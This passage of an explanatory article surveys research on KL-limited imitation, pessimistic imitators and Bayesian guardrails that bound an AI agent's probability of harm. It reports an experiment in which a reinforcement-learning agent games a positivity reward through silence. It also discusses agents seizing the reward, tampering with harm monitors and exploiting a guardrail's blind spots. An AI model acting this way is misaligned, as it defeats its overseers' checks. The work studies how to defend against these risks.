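extra bits. Here $U$ is the agent's utility function, $v$ is the level of utility the policy must exceed, $\xi(h)$ is the predictor's probability for the history, and $d$ is a small constant.

Together, the models that switch have at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the predictor's weight. Once $E$ has happened, the agent can therefore follow the switched policy for the rest of its life with a total penalty of at most $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the limit would be about 21 nats. This limit doesn't depend on how long the agent lives or how cautious the person has always been.

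More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that the predictor has never seen. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous amounts of training data.

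A different measure of distance wouldn't necessarily be safer. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If designers limit this distance instead, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximize its utility, even if the designers have a perfect copy of the person's policy. A limit on KL at least rules out anything the predictor gives a probability of exactly zero.

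### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, then close to the best available language models. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral also served as the predictor, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

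With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring system treated each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early to establish a pattern of silence, and continuing the pattern used little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only part of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

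A separate language model, GPT-3.5, compared the conversations in pairs. It chose the original predictor's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. Under a 10-nat limit, an agent can always do something that the predictor would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even that small a share of real conversations.

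The experiment supports the claim that an agent can incur a penalty once for starting a simple, unlikely pattern and then continue it with little further penalty. It doesn't test the claim that maximizing reward is simple to describe, since silence is simple for other reasons. It also used only six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

The theorem assumes a predictor with unlimited computation and shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the budget. A real training process might not find that policy. To conclude that the policy would be dangerous, one must also assume that an agent can come close to maximum reward only by doing something its designers don't want, such as taking control of the reward.

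### Imitation with a short list of trusted models

The agent in the folder example could exploit the predictor's ignorance because the predictor averages over its models of the person. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed instead gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it keeps gives that action. It keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The resulting probabilities form a semimeasure because they can add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the missing probability to ask the person.

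Suppose a person chooses between two routes by tossing a coin. If the imitator's only model is a fair coin, both routes have probability 0.5, and it never asks. If its models are the two possible biases of coin B, the first route has probability 0.8 under one model and 0.2 under the other. Each route's lowest probability is then 0.2. These add up to 0.4, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability, 0.6. If its models are recordings, and the ones it keeps predict different next choices, both minimum probabilities are zero and it always asks.

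With the two biased coins, the imitator soon stops asking. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, it drops the wrong model once the person has made five more choices that favour the right model than choices that favour the wrong one, since the odds are then 1,024 to 1. The chance that it ever drops the true model is at most $\alpha$ divided by that model's prior weight, or 0.2% here.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran a larger example with 531,441 models. An imitator recommended restaurants on behalf of a travel agent whose choices were partly random, to suit clients who wanted variety. Each client would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching the probabilities that client wanted. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

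The guarantees are much weaker than this performance. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Bigr]\le|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr),$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. For the two routes, the right side is about $1.2\times10^{11}$, although the imitator usually stops asking after a handful of choices. Another theorem states that events which are sufficiently unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. With the same numbers, its bound says nothing even about a single step unless the person's own probability of causing the event is below about $10^{-2{,}100}$. Events that the person would never cause are easier, because while the true model is on the list, the imitator gives any action with zero probability under that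 model a probability of zero.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual predictor with this imitator when training an agent. As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a given KL of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the person. In the folder example, the model in which the person never deletes the folder sets the minimum to zero, which rules out deletion. If every trusted model gives deletion a probability of one in a hundred, the agent can still delete the folder, but each deletion counts toward its KL limit.

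Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name two main weaknesses. The true model must be in the class, and designers need to estimate its prior weight to choose $\alpha$. They concede that any computational model of a real person will be wrong to some extent. Limiting the class to fast programs makes the imitator computable, but nobody knows how to approximate it well with large neural networks. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

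### A bound on the probability of harm

A designer could also leave the agent's goals alone and check each action before the agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies such a check, called a guardrail, which rejects an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

Suppose all plausible theories assign one action a 0.009 probability of harm. For a second action, a theory with weight 0.99 predicts no harm, and a theory with weight 0.01 predicts harm with probability 0.9. The weighted average for the second action is also 0.009, so a guardrail that rejects actions only when their average probability of harm exceeds 0.05 accepts both. But if the less likely theory is true, the second action's probability of harm is 0.9, a hundred times the average.

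Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory predicts. They select plausible theories by the same rule, with the same $\alpha$, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau),$$

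where $\mathcal{T}^\alpha$ is the set of plausible theories. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or less, both theories about the second action are in the set, so the bound is 0.9 and the guardrail rejects it. The bound for the first action stays at 0.009.

The separation depends on stochastic theories. If every theory is deterministic, each assigns harm a probability of 0 or 1, so the bound is also 0 or 1. A small chance of an accident then either disappears from the bound or blocks the action entirely, depending on which recordings count as plausible.

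A simpler version of the bound multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, takes the largest result, and divides it by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight. This is easier to estimate but often useless. If the prior weight is 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the divisor is 0.00001, and the bound for the second action is 900. A tighter result holds when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm assigns harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's actions usually change what it observes.

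The bound can also cover ignorance that more data won't remove. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will happen and another predicts when the monitoring system will record harm. While the system works, the two fit the data equally well. If someone tampers with the system, the second theory fits the records better, even though it is wrong. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories remain plausible until the system first fails. If tampering also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject an action that would tamper with the system for the first time.

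### False alarms

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions. Each action gives a noisy reward that depends on one of 1,024 hidden settings, and any reward above a fixed limit causes an explosion that ends the game. The actions with the highest rewards are therefore often the most dangerous. The player must learn the setting and also allow for the noise that remains once it knows the setting.

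Over 10,000 games, the guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ caused few explosions, but it rejected almost every action and earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. A 90% guarantee with equal prior weights would require $\alpha$ below about 0.0001, where false alarms are the main problem.

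Even perfect knowledge of the true theory doesn't make a high threshold safe. If every action carries a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93%. The guardrail limits the risk of one action at a time, so the designer still has to choose a threshold low enough for the agent's whole lifetime.

False alarms may persist however much data the guardrail has. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit even an enormous data set and still predict harm from a harmless action. The twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof is such a theory. It predicts disaster after an event that has never happened, which makes the pessimistic agent safe but would also make a guardrail reject harmless new actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour, but they leave finding a limit on false alarms as an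 open problem.

The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is in the class and that the guardrail has the exact weights of all theories. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the weights, and finding the most cautious plausible theory is even harder. The agent might then learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

### Guardrails based on a trained predictor

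*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the idea from a theorem towards a system design. It proposes using a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own, as a guardrail. The Scientist AI would check another AI's actions and block those whose estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. It would also reject questions about scenarios with a probability close to zero, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. This caution creates another source of false alarms, since a guardrail may give a very low probability to a situation that is merely new to it.

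In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Their predictor estimates the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would reach from a fixed set of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor can estimate how likely a claim is to be true instead of imitating what people say. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

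They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm too far. For such predictors they prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\cdot R.$$

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss, $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C$ were 1,000, for example, the bound would be one in a billion.

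Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training should favour those errors. These arguments concern systems that nobody has built, and the theorem doesn't supply either number. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that a network could also develop goals that it never expresses in words, but reply that it would still have to make the coordinated errors they consider rare.

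Their safety bound doesn't require unlimited computation or a true hypothesis in the class, although their claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of data and computation. The bound doesn't need a true hypothesis because it measures danger with the ideal Bayesian's probabilities instead of the true ones. Their argument leaves open whether there is enough data for those probabilities to reflect the real hazards. For the second of the two actions above, an ideal predictor would report the average probability of harm, 0.009, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action. A guardrail using the 2024 bound would reject it because one plausible theory predicts harm with probability 0.9.
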